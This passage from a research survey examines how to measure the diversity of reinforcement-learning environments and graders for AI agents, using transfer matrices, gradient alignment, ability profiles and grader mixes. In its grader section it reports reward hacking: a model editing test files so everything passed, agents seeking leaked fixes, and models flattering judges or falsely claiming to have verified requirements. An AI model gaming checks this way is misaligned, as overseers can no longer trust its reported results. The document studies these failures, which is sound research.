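In Xi and colleagues' results, environments with longer attempts did not transfer better, though we might expect them to if long tasks taught more general skills. Training on SearchQA, which allowed only five turns per attempt, raised the larger model's scores in other environments by an average of 5.9 points, while training on ALFWorld, which allowed 30 turns, raised them by 3.1. A turn limit is a rough measure of horizon, and the environments differ in many other ways, but Liu and colleagues' planning measure is no better as evidence.

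Training on shorter tasks can also help with much longer ones. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that success rates rose on all six outside benchmarks after one pass of reinforcement learning over 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. One of those benchmarks has hours-long tasks with no counterpart in training. The training and test tasks were all coding, so transfer across horizons may be easier when the domain stays the same. None of these studies varied horizon while keeping everything else fixed, though TaskCraft's adjustable chains of tool calls would allow it.

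The evidence on dynamics is somewhat clearer. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports on agents trained in generated environments whose rules they had to work out by acting. Scores rose by an average of 0.56 on held-out environments from the training families and 0.63 on unseen families that posed similar optimization problems. The gains were less than half as large on unseen families that changed the structure of the decision (0.24) or restricted the agent's chances to probe the rules (0.16). This fits the results from the negotiation games, where transfer also depended on the structure of the problem.

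### AutoEnv and responses to the same learning method

Another way to compare environments is to use the same method to improve an agent in each one and see how much it helps. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides data for this. The researchers had language models write environments from 100 themes, at an average cost of $4.12 each. Of these environments, 65 passed automatic checks, and the researchers kept 36, with 358 levels in total.

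Their main learning methods don't change the model's weights. After the agent attempts some levels, a stronger model reads the record of those attempts and edits either the agent's prompt or its code. It bases the edit either on the environment's rules, as far as it can infer them, or on the agent's mistakes. This repeats for up to ten rounds. Combining these choices with two ways of selecting which versions to keep gives eight methods. The table shows how four of them changed scores in three environments, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agent.

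| Environment | Edit prompt, using rules | Edit prompt, using mistakes | Edit code, using rules | Edit code, using mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14.3 | 0.0 | +8.6 | 0.0 |
| 26 | 0.0 | −10.5 | +19.1 | 0.0 |
| 33 | +15.2 | +8.5 | +7.2 | +7.3 |

Each row is a response profile, and we can compare two profiles by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity is 0.83 for environments 1 and 33, 0.45 for 1 and 26, and 0.11 for 26 and 33, so environment 26 is the least like the other two. Zhang, Peng and colleagues did not calculate these similarities, but their results include the numbers needed to do so.

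Matching response profiles are weaker evidence that two environments are similar than differing profiles are that they differ. Environments 1 and 33 both improve when the prompt explains the rules, but their rules may have nothing in common, so the prompt that helps in one could be useless in the other. Measuring transfer would show this, but comparing response profiles cannot. The profiles also depend on the model. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the agent, the similarity between environments 1 and 26 falls from 0.45 to −0.28. The scores are also noisy because each environment has only about ten levels, which the researchers ran three times, so one more success can change a score by 3.3 points.

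They also report that the benefit of any single method shrinks as environments are added. The best method gained 8.0 points on a subset of six environments but only 3.0 on all 36. However, they tried eight methods with DeepSeek on the subset and four with Gemini-2.5-Flash on the full set, so the number of environments was not the only difference. Their chart of the decline adds environments in order of gain, from largest to smallest, so the average has to fall. Choosing the best of the four methods for each environment would have gained 8.3 points across the 36. This shows that environments respond differently to the methods, though choosing the best method after seeing the results also inflates the gain by chance.

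### Counting with a lopsided matrix

Transfer between two environments can differ by direction. In Xi and colleagues' larger model, training on SearchQA improved BabyAI performance 61% as much as training on BabyAI itself did, while training on BabyAI made SearchQA performance slightly worse. Most similarity measures are symmetric, and averaging the two directions to fit them hides this difference. With negative transfer set to zero, the averaged matrix gives a Vendi score of about 4.7 for the five environments, which suggests that there is almost no redundancy among them.

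A directional count would be the size of the smallest set of training environments that gives every other environment at least half of its direct gain. For the larger model the count is four, because training on any one of WebShop, SearchQA or TextCraft gives at least half of BabyAI's direct gain. For the smaller model it is five. The counts differ partly because the larger model already scored 67% on BabyAI, so its direct gain was small and easy to match. A developer who dropped BabyAI on this evidence would also need to check that the gains hold when training on a mixture of environments.

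The small number of environments is the hardest problem to fix. Five environments give 20 transfers between different environments, but these results are not independent. The four in each row come from one trained model, so one unlucky run can distort all four. With so few environments, almost any property of BabyAI could explain why it transfers badly, including its list of valid actions, its frequent rewards or its small training set of 810 tasks.

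Researchers could test such explanations with AutoEnv, which stores an environment's rules, the information it reveals and its wording in separate layers of code, so they can change one and keep the others. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues changed the wording of some environments to reverse the displayed meanings, so that poison might appear to heal, scores fell by 68.8% although the rules were the same. They measured only performance, not transfer. Training on each version and testing on the others would show whether changing the wording or changing the rules makes two environments more distinct. Zhu and colleagues built matrices for the text and image versions of their environments, and found that training on one environment hurt performance on the others more in the image versions.

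## Measuring similarity by gradients and by the abilities used

Building a transfer matrix requires a full training run for every environment. Two other methods use less compute because they need only a sample of attempts in each environment. The first compares the directions in which training on each environment would change the model's weights, and the second compares the abilities agents use to solve the environments. Zhu and colleagues combined the two methods to pick 30 training environments from a pool of 200.

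### Why gradients approximate transfer

A training step changes the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss, which in reinforcement learning falls as expected reward rises. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which the loss on environment $i$ rises fastest, so training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, to $\theta - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A first-order Taylor expansion, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, apply to GRPO, gives the effect of this step on another environment $j$:

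$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

If the dot product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive, practice on $i$ also reduces the loss on $j$. Dividing it by the lengths of the two gradients gives the usual measure of gradient alignment, the cosine:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}.$$

A step on $j$ would lower $j$'s loss by about $\eta \lVert g_j \rVert^2$. A step of the same length on $i$ would lower $j$'s loss by about that amount times the cosine. The cosine is therefore a one-step version of the ratio $T_{ij}/T_{jj}$, which is the gain on $j$ from training on $i$ as a fraction of the gain from training on $j$ directly. When the cosine is near 1, a step on $i$ helps $j$ almost as much as a step on $j$ would. When it is near 0, the step has almost no effect on $j$, and when it is near −1, the step raises $j$'s loss by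 almost as much as a step on $j$ would lower it.

Unlike transfer, the cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot show when one direction does more harm than the other. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that a model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a chat-only model, while the reverse order lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points.

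Researchers first used these comparisons to help one model learn several tasks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative, and removed from each the part that opposed the other. They thought conflict harmed learning only when one gradient was much larger and the loss curved sharply. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, took a gradient step on one task and measured how much another task's loss changed. This measure accounts for curvature, and one task's effect on another can differ from the reverse effect. Task groups chosen this way performed better than groups chosen by cosine on a set of face images, and equally well on a set of indoor scenes.

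### Turning gradients into an effective number

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to measure the diversity of a whole training set. To calculate their measure, G-Vendi, the researchers compute a gradient for each example with a small model, scale it to length 1 and compress it to 1,024 numbers. They then calculate the Vendi score using the cosine similarity between the compressed gradients.

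They trained over 300 models on subsets of synthetic data that were similar in size and quality. On unseen benchmarks, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and performance was 0.90 for mathematics and 0.89 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations for a Vendi score based on text embeddings were 0.75 and 0.84. For mathematics, a measure based on skill labels assigned by language models had a correlation of 0.81.

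One of their comparisons resembles the problem of templates. They made one set of 10,000 examples from many seed problems and few personas (descriptions of people used to vary the topic and phrasing), and another of the same size from few seed problems and many personas. The text-based score was slightly higher for the set with many personas, 24.5 to 22.0. G-Vendi was higher for the set with many seed problems, which had more kinds of reasoning, 63.2 to 51.9, and the model trained on that set did much better on unseen benchmarks.

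These correlations come from models that imitated written solutions, so they may not hold for reinforcement learning. Under the assumptions of the theoretical analysis in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), imitation gradients from different tasks share a direction that keeps their cosine above zero. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, which cancels that direction. Low cosines may therefore be normal in reinforcement learning.

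G-Vendi also ignores the sign of the cosine between two environments' gradients, so two environments with a cosine of −1 get a score of 1, the same as two duplicates. A developer would want to tell these cases apart, because duplicates waste compute, while conflicting environments can undo each other's training.

### What happened with 200 visual environments

Zhu and colleagues collected environments that show puzzles, board games, mazes and graphs as images. They kept 30 for testing, so training on "all" environments means training on the other 170. Every main run used 7,680 training samples, so each environment got 384 samples in a set of 20 but about 45 in a set of 170. This drop in samples per environment is an obvious possible reason why performance rose and fell unevenly as they added environments.

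In a test of this explanation, every environment got 256 samples, so total training grew with the number of environments. Success on the held-out environments still peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Too little training per environment therefore can't fully explain the decline.

Mixed training lowered scores by 10.7% with images and 1.3% with text, but the comparison used only six environments. Zhu and colleagues found more extreme gradient cosines in the visual version, including several strongly negative ones, and attributed the larger drop with images to conflict between environments.

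The transfer matrices support this explanation less well than the paper suggests. On average, training on one environment raised scores on the other five by 3.8 points in the visual version and 4.3 in the text version. Nearly half of the visual drop came from a small Sudoku, where the score fell from 72.9% to 59.1%, yet training on any one of the other five environments lowered the Sudoku score by at most 1.7 points. If the mixed run used the same total amount of training as each single-environment run, the mixed model had only a sixth of the practice on each environment, and perhaps visual Sudoku needed more.

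### Ability profiles and the selection rule

To profile the abilities an environment requires, Zhu and colleagues collected 40 attempts at it, 20 by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 20 by the stronger Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5 then divided each attempt into steps and labelled the ability used in each, such as planning a path or satisfying constraints. It merged labels with the same meaning, and the researchers dropped any with a frequency below 10%. GPT-5 sorted the rest into core abilities, which are essential to the task, and soft ones, such as formatting the answer. The profile records how often each ability appears and which abilities follow one another. The researchers found 72 core abilities across the 200 environments.

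The selection rule, Ability-aware Environment Selection, starts with an empty set $S$ and repeatedly adds the environment $e$ with the largest gain:

$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{new coverage} - \text{redundancy} - \text{conflict}.$$

New coverage is the total weight of the abilities in $e$ that $S$ lacks, with core abilities weighted more heavily. Redundancy is the similarity between the profile of $e$ and the closest profile in $S$. Conflict is the size of the most negative cosine between $e$ and any member of $S$, or zero if none is negative. Each term can have its own multiplier, but Zhu and colleagues set all three to 1.

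Here is how the rule would choose between four invented environments, with a weight of 1 for a core ability and 0.3 for a soft one:

- A key maze uses four core abilities: exploring, remembering, planning a route and using objects.
- A plain maze uses the first three of those.
- A box puzzle uses route planning, predicting effects and checking the result, plus one soft ability, undoing mistakes.
- A Sudoku uses constraint satisfaction and checking the result.

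At the first step, no environment has been chosen yet, so there is no overlap or conflict and each environment's gain is its total weight. The key maze has the largest gain, so it is chosen first. The second step compares the remaining three environments with the key maze.

| Environment | Gain at step 1 | New coverage at step 2 | Redundancy | Cosine with key maze | Gain at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
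| Key maze | 4.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Plain maze | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Box puzzle | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Sudoku | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The box puzzle offers the most new coverage, but it overlaps and conflicts with the key maze, so the rule selects the Sudoku instead. In the real pool, the rule added environments until the chosen set covered all 72 core abilities, which took 30 environments. Of these, 22 require a single answer and only eight involve several turns, which means much of this evidence concerns tasks with very short horizons.

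### How the selected environments performed

The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on the 30 held-out environments. Single-turn scores are success rates, and multi-turn scores are rewards scaled to a common range.

| Training set | Environments | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random, spread across human-made categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
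| Chosen by similarity of descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Chosen by similarity of code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Selection rule | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| Selection rule without redundancy penalty | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Selection rule without conflict penalty | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |

Training on the 30 selected environments beat training on all 170 by 3.4 points on single-turn tasks and 3.9 on multi-turn tasks. Some of this advantage came from extra practice on each environment. When every environment had 256 samples, training on all 170 took 5.7 times as much data and scored 20.5 on single-turn tasks and 9.8 on multi-turn tasks. The selected 30 still led by 0.5 points on single-turn tasks, which could easily be chance, and by 2.4 on multi-turn tasks, though that gap was measured on just ten test environments.

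These scores are also hard to reconcile with the scaling test, where an unselected set of 60 environments reached 36.4% with the same 256 samples each. If both tests used the same scale, the 60 unselected environments scored far higher than the selected 30.

Removing the conflict penalty hurt results the most, which suggests that gradients provide information the ability profiles miss. The sets without a penalty also needed more environments to cover every ability, so each environment got less training.

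Zhu and colleagues chose the set of environments using attempts and gradients from the 4-billion-parameter model, but training on it also helped the 8-billion-parameter version and InternVL3-8B, a model from another family. InternVL3-8B scored 18.3 on held-out single-turn tasks after training on the selected set and 13.4 after training on the random one.

### The separate effect of the difficulty curriculum

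The main result, an average relative gain of 143.2% over the untrained models, comes from combining selection with a difficulty curriculum. At first, the agent gets small puzzles with four text aids: a description of the image, the key facts about the state, hints and the rules. The puzzles grow as its success rate rises. Once it does well enough on full-size puzzles, the trainer removes one aid and returns to small puzzles. This repeats until only the image and a basic task description remain. Zhu and colleagues call these aids a harness, but the aids supply information rather than connect the model to tools.

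The headline figure also averages results from held-out environments with results from those in the selected training set, where gains are much larger. The table shows the two groups separately, averaged over both sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Training | Average relative gain, all tests | Held-out environments only |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 43.4% | 12% |
| Random 30 | 44.6% | 4% |
| Random 30 with curriculum | 73.7% | 15% |
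| Selected 30 | 95.6% | 44% |
| Selected 30 with curriculum | 143.2% | 71% |

On held-out environments, selection alone helped much more than the curriculum alone. The percentage gains look large because the starting scores were low. For example, the smaller model's rise from 9.5 to 16.8 on held-out multi-turn tasks is a 77% gain. On three general tests of visual reasoning, selection and the curriculum together raised scores by an average of only 1.5% for the smaller model and 0.4% for the larger one.

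### How reliable gradients are

Gradient alignment changes as a model learns. Yang and colleagues tracked it across six reasoning domains and found that the domains were about equally aligned with one another for about the first 50 steps. After that, reasoning about tables became the most aligned with the other domains, and mathematics and coding became the least aligned. This roughly matched their transfer matrix, in which training on tables was among the most helpful to other domains and training on mathematics the least.

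They also used the cosines to choose the next training domain, which added less than 1% to training time. The smaller of their two main models averaged 33.9% with this method and 32.1% when the choice depended only on how much the model was learning from each domain. So alignment can be useful in reinforcement learning if researchers keep remeasuring it. A single measurement before training, such as the one used to select the 30 environments, may become outdated.

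Gradient noise is a more basic problem. In *MorphAct* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), about 48% of gradient pairs from different robot tasks had a negative cosine, but so did 39% to 43% of pairs from the same task. A negative cosine between two small batches is therefore weak evidence of conflict. One remedy is to divide the average cosine between environments by the average cosine between batches from the same environment. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, the underlying alignment is about 0.5, assuming both environments are equally noisy.

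The robots learned by imitation, which gives a signal for every example. Sparse rewards make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues estimated each environment's gradient from 100 samples with 16 attempts each. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, all 16 attempts at it fail 72% of the time, and a group of attempts that all fail contributes nothing to the gradient. If the model never succeeds, there is no gradient to compare. Yang and colleagues had to use an instruction-tuned version of Llama because the base model produced no correct answers in several domains.

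Even an accurate cosine describes only one small step. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 during the last two stages. But when they trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the mathematics and question answering gradients stayed close to zero. They suggest that small changes can do serious damage in directions where the loss curves sharply. Averaging over the whole model can also hide opposing effects. The two domains changed shared neurons in opposite directions in some early layers and in similar directions in some later ones.

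*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction more directly. The cosine was positive in nine of 16 runs, but some of those nine still had substantial damage after the next update. The correlation between the cosine and damage was only −0.19. A measure of how far each update reversed the previous one had a correlation of 0.40 with damage, though with 16 runs the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.69.

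### What ability labels leave out

Ability profiles depend on the models that make the attempts and on the model that labels those attempts. Half of the attempts came from a model that usually failed, so the profiles partly reflect its unsuccessful approaches. The researchers also wrote some of their own judgments into GPT-5's labeling instructions, such as assigning the same label to tracking cells as a grid rotates and to reading a grid in a spiral.

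The label matches the transfer results in that case. In the text version, training on the spiral task raised the rotation score to 92.8%, slightly above the 92.0% from training on rotation itself, and transfer in the other direction was almost as strong. But a broader label could have grouped together tasks that don't help each other, and a narrower one could have put these two in separate groups.

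The profiles also don't depend on what the grader rewards. Suppose two copies of an environment are identical except that one rewards passing attempts and the other rewards failing ones. The same set of attempts would give both copies the same ability profile, but every advantage in GRPO would change sign, so the gradients would have a cosine of −1. Gradients can therefore reveal a difference between graders that doesn't show up in ability labels, provided the difference changes the rewards. It doesn't in the platform game where the coin is always at the end of the level, so rewarding the coin and rewarding the end produce identical gradients.

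## How varied the graders are

Two environments that require the same abilities can still train different behaviour, because the grader determines which attempts earn a reward. The surveys' definitions of diversity don't include graders, so a developer has to examine graders separately.

### Six sources of reward

An exact-match grader compares the agent's final answer with a stored one and returns 1 or 0. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, the mathematics grader tidies the formatting, then uses an algebra program to check whether the two answers are equal. Graders like this reject right answers in an unexpected form and accept right answers that the agent guessed or got from a leak. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment for diagnosing faulty GPU training jobs, whose grader is similar but gives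 partial credit. A simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 on an early version because the prompts revealed the answers. After this was fixed, the same rule scored 0.296.

Unit tests run the agent's code and return either the fraction of tests it passes or a 1 for passing them all. They cover only the cases someone thought of, so they accept some faulty code. They can also reject a sound fix that works differently from the original one. An agent can learn to satisfy the tests instead of fixing the program. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test file so that everything passed. An agent can also look for the official fix. To prevent this, NVIDIA's developers deleted all later changes from each repository's history and blocked commands that could download them again, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

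A final-state check compares the database, files or app with the result the task should produce. The grader for office tasks in JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) replays the agent's actions on calendars, email and other tools and compares the outcome with the correct state. A check like this covers only the fields it compares. An agent asked to refund an order may pass without confirming that the customer qualifies, or after changing an unrelated record. The check may also reject a different outcome that the customer would have accepted.

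With a rubric, a judge model decides whether an attempt meets each item on a list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual calculation, a normalized weighted score. If $s_k$ is 1 when the attempt meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The rubric may omit something important, and the judge may misapply it. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that agents exploit both weaknesses, by meeting the rubric's literal criteria while overall quality falls and by catering to the judge's biases. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) notes that judges are swayed by an answer's length and position and favour their own writing. Some models have written long, favourable evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Judges are also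 inconsistent. When Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 attempts five times each, the reward flipped at rates of 9% to 24%, depending on the model.

Learned reward models give a score without a list of criteria. The one for search tasks in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. It gives each response a score $r$, and the predicted probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

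$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. The reward model can only estimate quality from patterns in its training pairs, so an agent that trains against it for long enough finds responses that score well without being good. Agents commonly do this by writing longer responses, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) builds a length penalty into its reward model to stop responses from growing.

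Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for millions of attempts, so developers mostly use them to train reward models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a reward model that learned partly from human preferences and supplied rewards throughout training. People can reward only what they notice, and they may prefer an answer that flatters them. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to reinforcement learning on user preferences.

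### What model reports disclose

Few developers publish both the graders they use and how much of the training each one covers. The table shows each grader's share of training prompts in three mixes for which both are public.

| Domain | Olmo 3 Think | Mellum 2 Instruct | Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29%, answer match | 23%, mostly answer match | 5%, judge compares answers |
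| Code | 22%, tests | 22%, mostly tests | 5%, tests |
| Instruction following | 29%, constraint checks | 19%, constraint and format checks | – |
| Tool use | – | 14%, partly final-state checks | – |
| Puzzles | – | 13%, a checker for each type | – |
| Science and general knowledge | – | 9%, multiple choice | 90%, judge compares answers |
| Chat | 20%, judge | – | – |

The mixes differ more in their graders than in their domains. All three include mathematics and code, but a judge model scores 95% of the prompts in the third column, 20% in the first and apparently few or none in the second. The figure for the second is uncertain because the *Mellum2 Technical Report* states that a program can check every prompt but also lists a judge model among the graders in use.

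The reasoning teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is one of several specialists whose skills NVIDIA trained into a single model. The other specialists had different graders. The agentic specialist trained only on executable terminal, software and search tasks, and a reward model compared the chat specialist's responses with those of another company's model.

Some reports list the kinds of grader used but not the share of each. Nemotron 3 Super trained in 21 environments, with rewards from sources including tests, rubrics and a learned reward model. According to Patel and AJ, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than 20 domains with three kinds of grader: fixed rules, a judge with a reference answer and a judge without one.

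Omitting a domain from the mix may matter as much as including one. None of Mellum 2's six domains covers safety. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct model's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench rose from 8.4% to 23.1%, although its scores on most ability tests improved. JetBrains didn't test whether a safety grader would have prevented the increase.

### Three meanings of diverse rewards

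A developer who claims diverse rewards could mean that the grading mechanism, the criterion for success, or the timing of rewards varies. Each can vary without the others.

The *mechanism* is how the grader reaches its score, for example by running hidden tests or asking a judge model.

The *criterion* is what earns the reward. The instruction-following graders in Olmo 3 and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) both use programs to check constraints such as a word limit. A response that meets four out of five constraints earns 0 from Olmo 3's grader and 0.8 from Apriel-Reasoner's. Only Apriel-Reasoner's grader gives an agent that can't meet the fifth constraint a reason to keep meeting the other four.

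The *timing* is when the reward arrives. A test suite could run once at the end or after every edit. As Huang and colleagues explain, rewards at the end make training more stable but don't show which steps helped. Rewards for each step give more guidance, but agents can collect them by repeating trivial actions, and the models that assign them often score intermediate steps too highly. Nemotron 3 Super's developers rewarded single turns in some agentic tasks when the model's action was similar to an expert's.

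### Three reward formulas for one search task

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, changed the criterion and kept the mechanism and timing fixed. They trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using GRPO with five attempts per question. In every run, a program compared the final answer with the reference at the end. They tried three formulas with three random seeds each:

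- Exact match gives 1 if the words match and 0 otherwise.
- F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", two of its three words are right and none is missing, so it earns 0.8.
- F1 with a floor also gives 0.1 to an answer that shares no words with the reference but has the correct format.

They then tested the models on seven sets of questions, six of them absent from training. The untrained model got 9.2% exactly right.

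| Training reward | Exactly right, average of three seeds | Gap between best and worst seed | Attempts without a usable answer | Searches per question after the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% | 5.2 points | 22.8% | 6.2 |
| F1 | 30.5% | 3.5 points | 12.7% | 3.4 |
| F1 with floor | 30.7% | 3.0 points | 5.0% | 4.3 |

The first two columns compare the best results within 180 training steps. The third column comes from the four test sets that require several linked facts. The last column comes from the training logs of one seed that ran for about 310 steps. All three models started that run at about 6.5 searches.

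Training on exact match gave the worst exact-match score, mainly because the model often failed to finish. Among completed attempts with two searches, it was slightly more accurate than the others. A wrong answer and no answer both received a reward of 0, so training did little to encourage the model to stop searching and give an uncertain answer. F1 could reward a guess for sharing a word with the reference, and the floor rewarded any well-formed guess.

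Jayadas and colleagues also suspect that exact match gave GRPO too little to learn from. Only about 5% of attempts were exactly right at the start of training. If attempts were independent, all five attempts would fail in 77% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. They didn't record how often this happened, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients.

In the longest run, the model trained with the floor got the highest training reward of the three but had the lowest peak rate of exactly right answers in training, because it received 0.1 for neat wrong answers.

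The evidence is limited to three seeds of one small model. Exact match ranked last with all three seeds. The probability of that happening by chance is 3.7% if the researchers had predicted that exact match would come last, and 11% if they had not. Exact match also partly caught up in the longest run. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of larger models in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the agent stopped answering. The effect of a formula seems to depend on the model, but the result still shows that a developer can affect how an agent uses its tools without changing the tools, the questions or the type of grader.

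### Measuring grader diversity in Olmo 3

Besides counting environments, researchers could measure the effective number of grader types, the share of reward that comes from one judge or rubric template, and the correlation between graders' errors. Olmo 3 Think's mix is a good one to try these measures on because its developers list the number of prompts from each dataset, although its tasks require a single response rather than a chain of tool calls.

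The first measure is the Hill number of order 1, with each grader type weighted by its share of training. Of the 104,869 prompts, 30,186 are for mathematics, 30,186 for instruction following, 23,110 for code and 21,387 for chat. The result depends on how finely we sort the prompts by grader type.

| How we sort the prompts | Kinds | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| By source dataset | 13 | 9.6 |
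| By grader, with chat judged with and without a reference answer counted separately | 5 | 4.5 |
| By grader, with all chat together | 4 | 4.0 |
| By whether a program or a model decides | 2 | 1.7 |

The second row assumes that only the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, lack a reference answer. The third row's method shows an almost even mix of the four grader types. The Nemotron reasoning teacher would score only 1.2 by this method, because a judge grades the responses to 95% of its prompts. But the method doesn't capture differences in criteria between graders of the same type, so it would count the three formulas for the search task as one type, even though they produced agents with different habits.

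For the second measure, a single model, Qwen3 32B, judges all of Olmo 3's chat prompts, which make up 20% of the Think mix and 29% of the separate Instruct mix. The judge's share of what Olmo 3 learns may be higher, because the developers discard any group whose attempts all earn the same reward. This often happens with pass-or-fail graders and rarely with a judge that can give any score from 0 to 1. If they discarded half of the other groups and no chat groups, the judge's share of the Think mix would rise from 20% to 34%. But a judge that scores every attempt between 0.7 and 0.8 produces much smaller advantages than a test suite that gives 0 or 1. The best version of this measure would therefore add up the absolute advantages that each grader produces during training.

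Stated weights can mislead for the same reason. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how environments respond to an agent. For tasks that have both a judge and a program, the judge's score counts nine times as much. But the judge gives 5 to 25 points while the program gives either 0 or 25, so passing the program's check adds 2.5 points to the weighted total. An attempt that fails the check can outscore one that passes only if the judge rates it more than about 2.8 points higher.

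The third measure requires every grader to score the same attempts, along with trusted labels that show when each grader is wrong. If $k$ graders' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine judge models was 0.39, so they were worth only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth 3.5, and found that different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. A simpler method is to correlate the scores themselves, as *RoPoLL* (2026) does for 13 judges, with results of 0.49 to 0.71. This can exaggerate the problem, because two accurate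 judges will also agree.

We can't calculate this for Olmo 3, since each prompt has only one type of grader. Its developers could have Qwen3 32B judge a sample of code attempts that the tests also score, and have experts label the same attempts. They should look especially at attempts that both graders wrongly pass, because training reinforces those errors.

Graders of different types probably share fewer errors than two judge models do. For example, a confident summary that might sway a judge model has no effect on a test suite. Wang and colleagues got their best results by giving a judge model a record of how the database had changed. They describe a judge without that record as the weakest option, but in their results it beat code checks alone in 8 of 12 comparisons. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the judge with the record, not from code being the better grader. *Prompt-Level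 Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that adding code checks to two model-based scores improved training.

### One judge for a thousand domains

Suppose that a developer builds environments in 1,000 domains, from tax advice to molecular biology, and has one model judge them all. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as

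$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the attempt, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. What makes an attempt good differs between tax advice and biology, but the bias can be the same in both.

Suppose that ending with "I have verified every requirement" adds 0.05 to the score in every domain, whether or not it is true, while learning a particular tax rule adds 0.5 in only one domain. Averaged over the 1,000 domains, the sentence adds 0.05 and the tax rule adds 0.0005. Claiming success is therefore the most widely rewarded behavior, even though the domains vary. Adding another thousand domains would halve the tax rule's average but not the sentence's, because the sentence would raise the score in the new domains too.

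Between two stages of training a research agent, *LiteResearcher* (2026) added science questions to the two existing sources, which raised the effective number of sources from 1.8 to 2.3. The same model judged every answer in both stages, so the effective number of judges stayed at 1.

Graders that share a single judge arguably still vary, because their rubrics differ. One rubric might reward a legal memo for citing the right statute, and another might reward a support agent for refusing an improper refund. An agent that behaved the same way in both tasks would fail at least one of them. Some evidence suggests that criteria matter even when a model does the judging. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that, in both mathematics and code repair, giving a judge a list of typical errors produced better models than the same kind of reward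 without the list.

This reply is right about the part of the score that follows the rubric. But the more the rubric leaves to the judge's discretion, the more the judge's bias can affect the score. The Nemotron reasoning teacher's judge compares answers with references, so it has much less room to reward style than a judge that scores the overall quality of a chat response. A 95% share for the reference-based judge may therefore be less worrying than a 20% share for the chat judge.

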